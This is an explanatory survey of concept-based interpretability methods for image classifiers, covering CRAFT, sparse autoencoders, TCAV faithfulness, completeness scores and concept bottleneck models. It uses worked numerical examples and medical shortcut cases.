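Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, let a piece of an image contain several concepts at once. They start with the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, because leaving out the errors could hide a bias. They take random rectangular crops, which avoids the blank filling that ACE puts around its irregular patches, and collect the crops' activations in a matrix A with one row per crop. They then look for two smaller matrices, U and V, that minimise

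½ ‖A − UVᵀ‖², with no negative entries in U or V

This is called non-negative matrix factorisation. Each column of V is a concept vector, and each row of U holds the amounts of the concepts in one crop. If the concept vectors are (1, 0, 2) for "saw blade" and (1, 1, 0) for "engine", a crop with the activations (3, 1, 4) is two parts saw blade and one part engine, because 2 × (1, 0, 2) + 1 × (1, 1, 0) = (3, 1, 4). Since nothing is negative, concepts can only add to one another, which tends to produce recognisable parts. For the class "chain saw", the concepts were the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

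CRAFT ranks its concepts by their total Sobol index instead of using TCAV. It multiplies the concept amounts in U by random numbers between 0 and 1, feeds the altered activations through the rest of the network, and computes how much of the variation in the class score involves each concept, alone or in combination with others. If a concept is too vague to name, the user can take the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorise their activations again at an earlier layer. Heatmaps show where each concept is in a picture. When a network misclassified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel", the two most influential concepts were dirt and what the researchers called ski pants, as worn by people clearing snow.

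To test whether such concepts help people understand a network, Fel and colleagues showed participants some of its predictions, with or without explanations, and asked them to predict its answers on new images. One network distinguished huskies from wolves and had a known bias. By the last session, participants predicted its answers correctly 95.5% of the time with CRAFT, 72.7% with ACE and 62.9% with no explanation. On a harder task, distinguishing two species of fox, participants were right 49.4% of the time with CRAFT and 58.8% with no explanation.

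CRAFT users have to supply images, choose the number of concepts and name the concepts it finds. The method also requires non-negative activations, which many older image networks have but not all newer ones do. More fundamentally, CRAFT looks for the concepts that best reconstruct the activations, so it could miss a shortcut that makes up little of the activations but strongly affects the class score.

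### One problem, several constraints

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that most concept discovery methods solve the same problem, known in engineering as dictionary learning. These methods all minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖², where V is the dictionary, and differ only in the constraints they place on U and V.

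| Method | Constraint |
| --- | --- |
| k-means clustering (ACE) | Each row of U has a single 1 and otherwise zeros |
| Principal component analysis | The concept vectors in V have length 1 and are at right angles to one another |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (CRAFT) | No negative entries in U or V |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes U from A, and each row of U has at most K entries that aren't zero |

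Each method's constraints determine what it will miss. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the activations vary most, so it can overlook anything that all images of a class share, such as the head in a set of dog pictures. Similarly, if every pneumonia image had a hospital tag, an analysis of only those images could miss the tag.

Fel and colleagues compared the first three methods on ten classes of photographs. For ResNet50, a standard image network, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for principal component analysis, 0.57 for non-negative factorisation and 0.66 for k-means, where 0 would be perfect, so all three methods left out a large part of what was in the activations. The researchers favour non-negative factorisation as a compromise because it rebuilds the activations almost as well as principal component analysis and uses fewer concepts per image.

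### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector a into a list of coefficients u, and the decoder adds up dictionary directions in those amounts to rebuild a. The dictionary is much larger than the activation vector, from twice to more than a hundred times its length, but only a few coefficients may be active for any one input. Researchers first used SAEs widely on language models, where the inputs are text, and then brought them to images. In the original version, training minimises

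‖a − Vu − b‖² + λ Σⱼ |uⱼ|, with u = ReLU(Wa + c)

where W, V, b and c are the quantities to be learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The λ term makes every active coefficient costly, so the SAE uses as few as it can. It also makes the remaining coefficients smaller than they should be. The popular TopK version avoids this by keeping only the K largest coefficients. With K = 2 and encoder outputs of 0.2, 1.5, −0.3, 0.9 and 0.1, it keeps 1.5 and 0.9 and sets the rest to zero, so the reconstruction is 1.5v₂ + 0.9v₄ + b.

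Factorisation usually covers one class at a time and a small number of concepts. An SAE learns from small batches of data, so it can process millions of images across all classes and learn thousands of concepts. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with versions of non-negative factorisation on four large image networks. For the same number of active concepts, the SAEs rebuilt the activations more accurately.

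Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and their variants are among the most widely used tools for extracting concepts, according to *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026). Researchers use them on images to recover object parts, textures and other attributes, as *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes. In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026), an SAE trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, activated an average of 24 concepts per picture, which for one picture included a swimming pool, a building and a tree. Another SAE in the comparison had a concept that mixed wheat with bread.

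Much of this work studies general-purpose image encoders, which turn images into activations that many tasks can use, rather than classifiers. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) fits SAEs to the encoder DINOv2, to models that combine images with text, and to models that generate images. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) trains a single dictionary of 8,192 entries for an encoder from the DINO family and for CLIP, which handles both images and text, and forces the same entries to be active in both models for the same input. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match between the two models' concepts was 0.80, compared with 0.22 for an earlier shared dictionary.

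A dictionary for an encoder doesn't show which concepts a classifier built on that encoder uses. If the classifier is a single linear layer, concept j adds uⱼ(q · vⱼ) to the class score, where uⱼ is the concept's coefficient, vⱼ is its dictionary vector, and q holds the layer's weights for that class. With a coefficient of 1.5 and q · vⱼ = 2, the concept adds 3 points. Kůr and colleagues prove that three common ways of measuring a concept's contribution agree in this linear case, and that the contributions plus a constant add up exactly to the score computed from the reconstruction. For more complicated classifiers, the methods can disagree. Researchers also train new classifiers, or probes, directly on the coefficients.

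Training an SAE requires only unlabelled inputs and a few settings, such as the size of the dictionary, but the resulting dictionary may have more than 100,000 entries, too many to name by hand. The usual solution, according to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), is to collect the inputs that activate an entry most and have a language model suggest what they have in common. These inputs may share several properties, so the model may name the wrong one. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, therefore give a vision-language model an empty image, increase the activation of one entry inside its image encoder, and ask the model what it "sees". They got the best names by combining this with the usual method. With any of these methods, the names are a language model's guesses, so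 an auditor should check them before relying on them.

SAEs can also miss concepts that are present. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from known directions and tried to recover them. The directions a TopK SAE learned had an average cosine similarity to the true ones of 0.98 (1 is a perfect match) when there were about 3,000 true directions, but only 0.18 when there were about 12,000. SAEs also did worse when some concepts were much rarer than others, as they are in real data. Two training runs on the same data can also produce quite different dictionaries. Choi and colleagues' method computes the best coefficients for each input separately instead of using an encoder, and it recovered the directions almost perfectly in all 16 of their artificial settings. Real activations may not be built this way, so these results are weaker evidence about actual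 networks.

### How much do the concepts cover?

A list of important concepts may still leave out most of what the network uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for this. They keep only how strongly each part of an input matches each concept vector, and train a small network to turn these numbers back into activations. They then feed the result through the rest of the classifier and measure its accuracy:

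completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (full accuracy − chance)

If a two-class network is 90% accurate, guessing is 50% accurate, and predictions from the concepts alone are 82% accurate, the completeness is (0.82 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.8.

Completeness is measured for a whole set of concepts, and leaving one out can reduce it to zero. Suppose a network predicts "yes" when a picture has either stripes or spots but not both, and each appears independently in half of the pictures. Knowing only whether a picture has stripes doesn't help predict the network's answer, so "striped" alone has a completeness of 0, while the two concepts together have a completeness of 1. TCAV would miss both concepts. Adding stripes raises the network's output for "yes" in pictures without spots and lowers it in pictures with spots, so the TCAV score is about 0.5.

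Yeh and colleagues also search for concept vectors that maximise the score, while rewarding vectors that closely match some group of patches and differ from one another. They tested this on artificial images of 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. People shown the patches closest to each vector identified all five shapes, compared with three for a version of ACE and just under four for k-means and principal component analysis. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, one of the concepts was a grass texture that counted towards squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. An auditor would want to know this, since these animals can also be photographed without grass.

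They also tried the method on text, with a small network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. A set of four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. The phrases closest to one of them often contained "worst" and "awful", and adding five such phrases to the end of each review reduced the average positive score from 0.52 to 0.10. The phrases for another concept mostly seemed to discuss the plot, so the concepts in a complete set may be hard to name. Räz likewise objects that the method gives little control over whether its concepts mean anything to people.

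A list of concepts can have a high completeness score and still omit features the classifier relies on. For example, the classifier that diagnosed pneumonia mainly from a hospital tag was right on 97.4% of the images. Its activations may also contain information about the lungs, from which a good classifier could reach 90% accuracy. The small network in Yeh and colleagues' procedure could learn to map lung findings to the activations that a tag would normally produce. A list of lung findings that omits the tag would then have a completeness score of (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.974 − 0.50), or about 0.84.

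Kůr and colleagues compare the outputs from the rebuilt activations with the classifier's original outputs, not with the correct labels. They prove that the average difference (measured as a root mean square) is at most L times the average reconstruction error, where L is the fastest rate at which the outputs can change with the activations. If L is 20, an average error of 0.1 in the activations allows an average difference of up to 2 in the class scores, which may be enough to change the diagnosis. To discourage such changes, *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for changed predictions to the factorisation.

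## Do extracted concepts match what the classifier uses?

An extracted concept can mislead because its name is wrong, as when a vector labelled "striped" actually represents grass. Even a correctly named concept can mislead if the classifier doesn't use its vector to compute the class. Studies, mostly of image networks, have found both problems.

### Readable but not used

A network can carry information about a hospital tag without using it. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first rises when the image contains a tag, and the second rises when there is a cloudy patch in the lung. The rest of the network computes the pneumonia score as twice the second activation. A probe can read the tag from the first activation, but adding a tag to the image won't change the score.

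TCAV measures how the class score responds to a small step along the concept vector. If the vector is (1, 0), TCAV correctly gives a sensitivity of 0, because the gradient is (0, 2). But suppose the first activation is noisy and most of the example pictures with a tag also show pneumonia. The linear classifier will then use both activations, and the vector might be (0.8, 0.6). This makes the sensitivity 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 on every image, so "hospital tag" gets the highest possible TCAV score even though the network ignores tags.

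*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that may instead be detecting how common a word is, since the two are correlated. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), many probes can be equally accurate while picking out different directions, so accuracy can't show which direction the network uses, if any. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites experiments in which removing a readable property from the activations often left the predictions unchanged.

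A network can also use information that a probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects and keep separate activations for each patch of the picture. In the middle layers, a probe read the count poorly from the patches containing objects, yet the activations for those patches influenced the answer. In the final layers, the probe read the count accurately from the same kind of patches, but their activations no longer influenced the answer. An auditor who chose the layer with the best probe accuracy would have studied activations that had no effect on the network's count.

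To find out whether a classifier uses a concept, researchers have to change the concept and see whether the output changes. *Why Fake?* (2026) does this for classifiers that detect faked images. It replaces one image's concept coefficients with those of another image and checks whether the classifier's answer then matches its answer for the other image.

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) argues that each concept needs one direction for detecting it and another for predicting the effect of increasing it. In the X-ray example, the probe detects the tag along (0.8, 0.6), but adding a tag moves the activations along (1, 0).

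Changing the activations works for any concept vector, but it can produce combinations that no real image would. Changing the image itself avoids this problem, as when DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on X-rays, but it is harder to do for a concept such as "narrowed joint space". If changing the activations doesn't affect the prediction, the classifier may still use the concept, because other parts of the network can carry the same information.

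### Different pictures, different explanations

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used two collections of labelled pictures, ADE20K and Pascal, to explain a single network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Both collections belong to Broden, the dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled for Network Dissection.

One of the methods predicts the network's answers from the objects in each picture. For "hockey arena", its top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the ADE20K dataset, but plaything and road with the Pascal dataset. Network Dissection gave 60 of the 123 units tested very different names depending on the dataset. For example, it named one unit "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal.

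Concept vectors also differed between Pascal and ADE20K. For 32 concepts that linear classifiers could detect well in both collections, the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, while random directions would average 0. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect this is because concepts appear at different rates in the two collections. For instance, dogs are in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20K's, and "dog" was among the top concepts for "corn field" only with Pascal. They recommend using example pictures that resemble the network's training data, but few collections have concept labels, so a hospital would probably have to label its own X-rays.

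They also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. They measured this with average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with the concept above pictures without it. They adjusted the scores for how common each concept or class is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom".

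Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. That seems too strong, because a network can combine several weak cues. If five independent cues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. The comparison also gives the classes an advantage, since the network was fully trained to recognise scenes, while each concept was learned only by a linear classifier on an existing network's activations. Still, an explanation that relies heavily on "screen door" is doubtful if screen doors are barely detectable in the activations.

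### Layers, entanglement and position

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested TCAV on artificial pictures for which they knew the right explanation. Each picture contains several small objects with a chosen shape, colour and texture, and a class such as "striped triangles" depends only on the properties in its name.

In one version, triangles were the only shape that could be red. TCAV gave "red" a high score for "striped triangles", although colour is irrelevant to that class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, whatever their colour, so it probably did not need red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had become similar, or entangled, because the two properties often occurred together. The same problem arose with the tag and the cloudy patch. It is worrying for audits because a shortcut is by definition correlated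 with the class.

TCAV scores can also change from layer to layer. Let f be the part of the network that turns one layer's activations a into those of a later layer. The vectors v₁ and v₂ for the same concept in the two layers have the same effect only if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every a

Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires f to be linear, apart from a component that repeats with every step of v₁. Neural networks are very unlikely to meet this condition. Even a single ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, violates it, because adding 1 to an input of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an input of −1 leaves the output at zero.

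"Cross" had a positive influence on one class according to one layer and a negative influence according to the next, although linear classifiers identified shapes from every layer with over 93% accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues scored how well the layers agreed on the direction of a concept's influence, from 0 for an even split to 1 for full agreement. The average was 0.84 for the artificial pictures and 0.87 for a standard photograph classifier. But 23% and 14% of the scores, respectively, were 0.5 or lower, which means at most three quarters of the layers agreed.

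Concept vectors can also depend on position. Example pictures with stripes on the left produce a vector for "stripes on the left", which may miss stripes on the right. Comparing this vector with one for stripes on the right shows whether the network treats the two sides differently. But if the hospital tags in the example pictures are all in the same corner, the vector may miss tags elsewhere and hide the network's use of them as a shortcut.

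Nicolson and colleagues then tried TCAV on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and concluded that their vectors for medical concepts could not give meaningful scores. Linear classifiers identified these concepts with only 50% to 65% accuracy when the contrasting pictures were random, and 60% to 75% when the pictures were labelled as lacking the feature. In the second case, the vectors for opposites such as "regular" and "irregular" blood vessels were often the most similar to each other, perhaps because they shared the same contrasting pictures. The results had still looked reassuring at first, because irregular skin features raised the score for cancer, as a doctor would expect, and possible shortcuts such as rulers and dark image borders often had no significant effect.

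The possible shortcuts were easier to detect, with accuracies of 80% to 90%, but the "ruler" concept raised the cancer score in one layer and lowered it in another. Nicolson and colleagues advise testing several layers, checking that related concepts have suitably related vectors, and mapping where in the image each vector responds. They don't recommend abandoning concept vectors.

### Making concepts match the predictions

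Methods that discover concepts without example pictures avoid some of these problems, but they usually look for concepts that best reconstruct the network's activations, which can miss information the classifier uses. Bhusal and colleagues took photographs that a network had classified correctly, replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions from its concepts, and ran the rest of the network. For the class "train", the network still classified only 40% of the photographs correctly.

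Their own method, FACE, minimises

½ ‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

where p holds the class probabilities computed from the original activations A, and q those computed from the rebuilt activations UVᵀ. The KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they move apart, and λ sets how much this counts. With FACE, the network kept all its correct answers in every class of this test. Removing FACE's most important concepts also reduced accuracy faster. On a scale where higher is better, this deletion score was 0.89 for FACE and 0.75 for CRAFT on photographs from ImageNet with one standard network.

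The mathematical guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It limits the absolute differences between p and q, summed over all classes, to at most √(2·KL). On that network, FACE's average KL was 0.22, which allows an average total difference of up to 0.66 out of a possible 2. CRAFT's KL was only slightly higher at 0.24, though the gap was wider on a second network (0.22 for FACE and 0.40 for CRAFT). The main results also leave out images that the networks misclassified, which matter more to someone looking for a shortcut.

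For a classifier that recognises grey hair, CRAFT's top concept was the hair, but FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take this as evidence that the network relies on the face. That may be right, since people with grey hair tend to have older faces, but changing the hair colour in the pictures would be a more direct test. They acknowledge that they haven't studied whether people can understand FACE's concepts.

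### Agreement between training runs

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn different dictionaries in different training runs, so it is hard to believe that every entry reflects something in the network. Choi and colleagues designed their encoder-free method, ConSDL, to reduce these differences. They trained it three times with different random seeds on each of two image encoders and two small language models, and matched the dictionary entries across runs. The matched entries had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and their coefficients had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six SAE designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best design on each measure.

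In artificial data, where Choi and colleagues knew the true directions, agreement between runs correlated with better recovery of those directions (0.90). Agreement is therefore a useful sign, but they note that it doesn't establish that a dictionary is correct. In a test on an image encoder, one variant of ConSDL had higher agreement across runs than the full method (0.85 against 0.78), but its dictionary contained more than 5,000 duplicates.

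ConSDL's entries were also about as useful for classification as those of ordinary SAEs. With one encoder, its five most informative entries scored 0.55 on image tasks, compared with 0.57 for the best SAE. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show which entries a classifier uses.

### Auditing concepts one at a time

In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) tested the concept outputs of two systems by changing the input images. One system, MedSAM, outlines structures in medical images, and the other is a vision-language model that answers questions about a picture. They used 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four public collections, and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They divided each photograph into about seven regions, blacked out 50 combinations of them, and recorded how each concept's score changed.

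If a concept score is faithful to the image, it should change more when more of the relevant area is hidden. For blood vessels, the correlation between the change in score and the amount of area hidden was 0.58 to 0.71 with the vision-language model, and statistically significant in all four collections. With MedSAM, it was 0.13 to 0.50 and never significant. MedSAM did better on lesions, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.62, two of them significant. The vision-language model's correlations for lesions were 0.18 to 0.45, and none was significant.

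Mollapour and colleagues also added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs and measured how much the new explanations overlapped with the original ones (1 means no change). MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc barely changed with the date, scoring 0.96 to 0.98, but those for blood vessels scored only 0.25 to 0.43 with the logo. The vision-language model's explanations for lesions scored 0.98 to 1.00 with the date, but its lesion scores were only weakly connected to the lesions, and explanations can be stable simply because the concept score hardly responds to the image.

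The individual figures are imprecise because each collection had ten photographs, but the differences between concepts are large enough to suggest that auditors should check each concept separately instead of approving a whole method. Mollapour and colleagues tested systems that report concepts, not a classifier that makes a diagnosis, and they say that their audit does not prove causation. A score for blood vessels may follow the vessels closely even if a diagnostic network does not use them.

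### How many concepts can people use?

A faithful explanation may still be too long to use. Network Dissection draws on 1,197 concepts, and Koh and colleagues' bird classifier uses 112. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people recruited online to mark which concepts were present in a photograph. They then saw a score for each of four scenes, calculated from the concepts they had marked, and guessed which scene the network had chosen. A comparison group saw example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

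| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Guessing at random would give 25%, so all four kinds of explanation may have helped. But concepts were at most five points better than example photographs, which took less time. The standard deviations of individual scores were 22 to 30 points, and with roughly 30 people per group, a five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

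Participants could choose explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and the longer ones matched more of the network's predictions. Even so, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 32. This limit partly reflects preference, since the share of correct guesses hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. It may also be too strict for professional auditors, who could read a ranked list without marking every concept in every image. But a dictionary with thousands of entries needs some way to select the few that matter.

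### Is a partial match good enough?

Some philosophers doubt that a match between part of a network and a human word means much without further interpretation. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, distinguishes the things a concept applies to from its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts. The meaning of "cat", for example, includes being an animal and usually having four legs and fur. Example pictures show only some of the things a concept applies to, so they don't settle its meaning. Räz also compares several methods and suggests testing them on artificial data with labels for the intermediate concepts as well as the classes. Nicolson and colleagues' artificial pictures are close to this kind of data.

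*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing it must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. Network Dissection tests only the first condition, and even its best examples overlap with the labelled regions by no more than about 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". When the Network Dissection team removed units in a later study, performance on the affected classes fell by only about 8% on average, though it fell by 50% in one extreme case.

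Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make little difference. That doesn't follow, because if many units do the same job, the network may cope without any one of them but still need some of them. The evidence does count against his main target, the idea that single units represent concepts. He is more favourable to TCAV, which he accepts as evidence that networks learn some human concepts.

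An auditor can reply that a partial match is often enough. Freiesleben himself notes that models usually represent things only approximately. Suppose a direction responds to hospital tags but also to other writing on an X-ray. If that direction raises the pneumonia score, the auditor still has a good reason to move some tags and see whether the score changes. A partial match is much less useful for showing that a classifier is safe, because to conclude that a network ignores tags, the auditor needs a concept that covers tags of every kind and in every position.

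### What unfaithful concepts mean for reliability

In an audit, a false all-clear is more serious than a false alarm, because the auditor can test an alarm by changing the images and lose only some time. The melanoma network's TCAV scores looked like those of a network that reasons as doctors do, so an auditor might have checked no further.

Repairs require more accurate concepts than audits do. Suppose a network computes the pneumonia score as 2c, where c is the activation for a cloudy patch, so the activation for a tag, t, has no effect. If a developer trusts the "hospital tag" vector (t, c) = (0.8, 0.6) and removes that direction from the activations, the score becomes 1.28c − 0.96t. The cloudy patch now counts for less, and a tag lowers the pneumonia score, so the repair has created a shortcut.

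Correcting a concept's value can fix an individual error only if the prediction depends on that value. Concept bottleneck models ensure this by design, though the values may carry information beyond the named concepts. With a concept extracted after training, a doctor could correct the value and see no change in the diagnosis.

When a new classifier is trained on extracted concepts, it matters less whether the original network used them, because the new classifier can learn which are useful. Wrong names are still a problem, because a developer who wants to leave out "hospital tag" could delete a different concept by mistake.

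Doctors who see the concepts next to a diagnosis are perhaps the most at risk of being misled, because they can rarely test whether the network relied on those concepts.

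## How do concept bottleneck models work, and do their concepts mean what their names say?

The concepts in a concept bottleneck model are part of its computation by design, unlike concepts extracted after training. But a neural network computes each concept's value, and that network is as hard to inspect as any other, so a value labelled "striped" may depend on much more than stripes.

### Encoder and predictor

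Koh and colleagues proposed a model with two parts. An encoder g turns an input x into k concept values, and a predictor f turns those values into a class, so the prediction is f(g(x)). A developer can turn almost any network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to k units, one for each concept, and training each unit to match its concept's labels. The encoder is usually a large image network, while the predictor can be as simple as a weighted sum.

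Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent: the encoder learns to predict the concept labels, and the predictor learns to predict the class from the true concept labels. The predictor first receives the encoder's output when the model is in use.
- Sequential: the encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's output, so it can adapt to the encoder's mistakes.
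- Joint: both parts learn at once, by minimising

Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

Here yᵢ is the true class of image i, cᵢⱼ is the true value of concept j in that image, and L_Y and L_C measure the errors on the class and on each concept. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the concept errors count. If λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network whose k units need not mean anything.

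The researchers tested all three on about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, and on about 36,000 knee X-rays, with ten concepts. For the X-rays, they measured the typical error (root mean square) in the predicted arthritis grade, which runs from 0 to 3.

| Model | Bird species, accuracy | Knee X-rays, typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent bottleneck | 76.0% | 0.435 |
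| Sequential bottleneck | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Standard network | 82.5% | 0.441 |
| Standard network that also learns the concepts | 83.8% | 0.425 |

The bottleneck models did slightly better than the standard network on X-rays and worse on birds. The network in the last row is a fairer baseline because it also learned from the concept labels. It was about as good as the best bottleneck models on X-rays and 4 to 8 points better on birds. So the gain on X-rays probably came mostly from the extra labels, and the bottleneck itself did little or nothing to improve accuracy.

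Concept labels can make up for a shortage of images, however. With a quarter of the X-rays, the sequential model did about as well as the standard network did with all of them. Koh and colleagues also worked out when a bottleneck should help in a simple case, where the concepts and the target are noisy linear functions of d input features. Given plenty of data, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

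((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² is the noise in the target and σ_C² the noise in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 features and a target ten times as noisy as the concepts, this is (0.01 × 10 + 1) / (10 + 1), or 0.1. If the concepts are much noisier than the target, the ratio can be close to 1 and the bottleneck may not help at all.

Concepts are easier to read from a network that was trained to predict them. The bottleneck models predicted about 97% of the bird concepts correctly, compared with 91% for linear probes on the standard network's activations.

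### Correcting a concept

Suppose a model decides whether a bird belongs to a certain species by computing the score

3 × striped − 2 × crest − 1

and converting it to a probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). For one photograph, the encoder gives "striped" a value of 0.1 and "crest" a value of 0.2. The score is 0.3 − 0.4 − 1 = −1.1, and the probability is 0.25. A birdwatcher who can see stripes sets "striped" to 1. The score becomes 3 − 0.4 − 1 = 1.6 and the probability rises to 0.83, so the model now names the species.

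In Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, the predictor takes the encoder's raw scores, which have no natural maximum. The researchers mark a concept as present by setting its score to the 95th percentile of the scores in the training data, and as absent by setting it to the 5th. They also correct related concepts together, since saying that a wing is red implies that it isn't black.

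An intervention changes a value in the model, so its effect on the prediction doesn't show that the concept causes the outcome. If arthritic knees are often swollen, correcting the value for "swelling" can improve the predicted grade even though swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

### Fewer labels, or more information

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) used other AI models to avoid labelling concepts by hand. GPT-3, a language model, lists features that might help to recognise each class, and CLIP, an image-and-text model, scores how well each training image matches each feature. The encoder learns to reproduce these scores, and a predictor with few non-zero weights learns to predict the class from them. GPT-3 may leave out an important concept, and CLIP works poorly in some specialised fields. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using experts'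 concept labels instead for medical datasets that already have them.

Some related designs use CLIP's scores directly as the concept values, and others use an object detector to find each concept in the image. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models start from a trained network and measure how far each image's activations lie along a set of concept vectors. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested three designs of this family with the experts' list of concepts, so that only the labels came from AI models. On some tasks, those labels differed considerably from the experts'. The bottleneck models often predicted the class correctly even when the concepts were poor, so good accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are sound.

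Other variants let more information reach the predictor. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number, and an intervention swaps one list for another. Hybrid models add unlabelled units alongside the concepts. These designs are meant to keep accuracy high when the set of concepts is incomplete (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*).

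### How a concept value can carry the class

Even a plain concept bottleneck model can pass on more than its concepts. Suppose a model has to distinguish horses from donkeys using only the concept "striped". None of the animals has stripes, so the concept should be useless. But the encoder gives horses a value of 0.02 and donkeys 0.10, perhaps because a donkey's coat looks slightly more like a zebra's. Rounded to 0 or 1, every value is correct. The predictor can still compute

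100 × striped − 6

which is −4 for horses and 4 for donkeys, and so give every donkey a 98% probability of being one. This is leakage, meaning that the value carries information about the class that isn't part of the concept. A user who sees 0.10 next to "striped" and helpfully changes it to 0 lowers the score to −6. The correction is true, and it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that jointly trained models learn information about the class in the layers before the concept layer. This is unsurprising, because joint training rewards the encoder for anything that helps predict the class. They thought independent training might be the only method at the time without such problems.

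Training the encoder separately doesn't remove the leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained an encoder on handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were therefore false for every image. They then trained a predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using only the encoder's two values. It was right 69% of the time, instead of the 50% expected if those values carried no information beyond the two concepts.

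The encoder was trained without the odd and even labels, so training could not have optimized it to pass them on. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) explains the effect with points on a plane. The concept is true for points above a line, and the encoder's value rises with height. One class contains the points far below the line and just above it, and the other contains the points just below it and far above it. A point's height is therefore almost enough to determine its class, even though the side of the line it is on gives no information about it. In the paper's experiment, a simple classifier was right 86% of the time when given the encoder's values and 50% when given those values rounded to 0 or 1.

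Rounding the concept values can reduce leakage, but it also discards real uncertainty. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, one class consisted of points for which nobody could tell whether the concept was true, and rounding reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 52%. They recovered most of the loss by running the encoder many times with random units switched off, rounding each result, and averaging. With this method, accuracy was 95% on the ambiguous points and stayed near 50% where only leakage could have helped. With many concepts, even rounded values may leak. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, each defined by a random cut through the data, captured a surprising amount of information about the digits.

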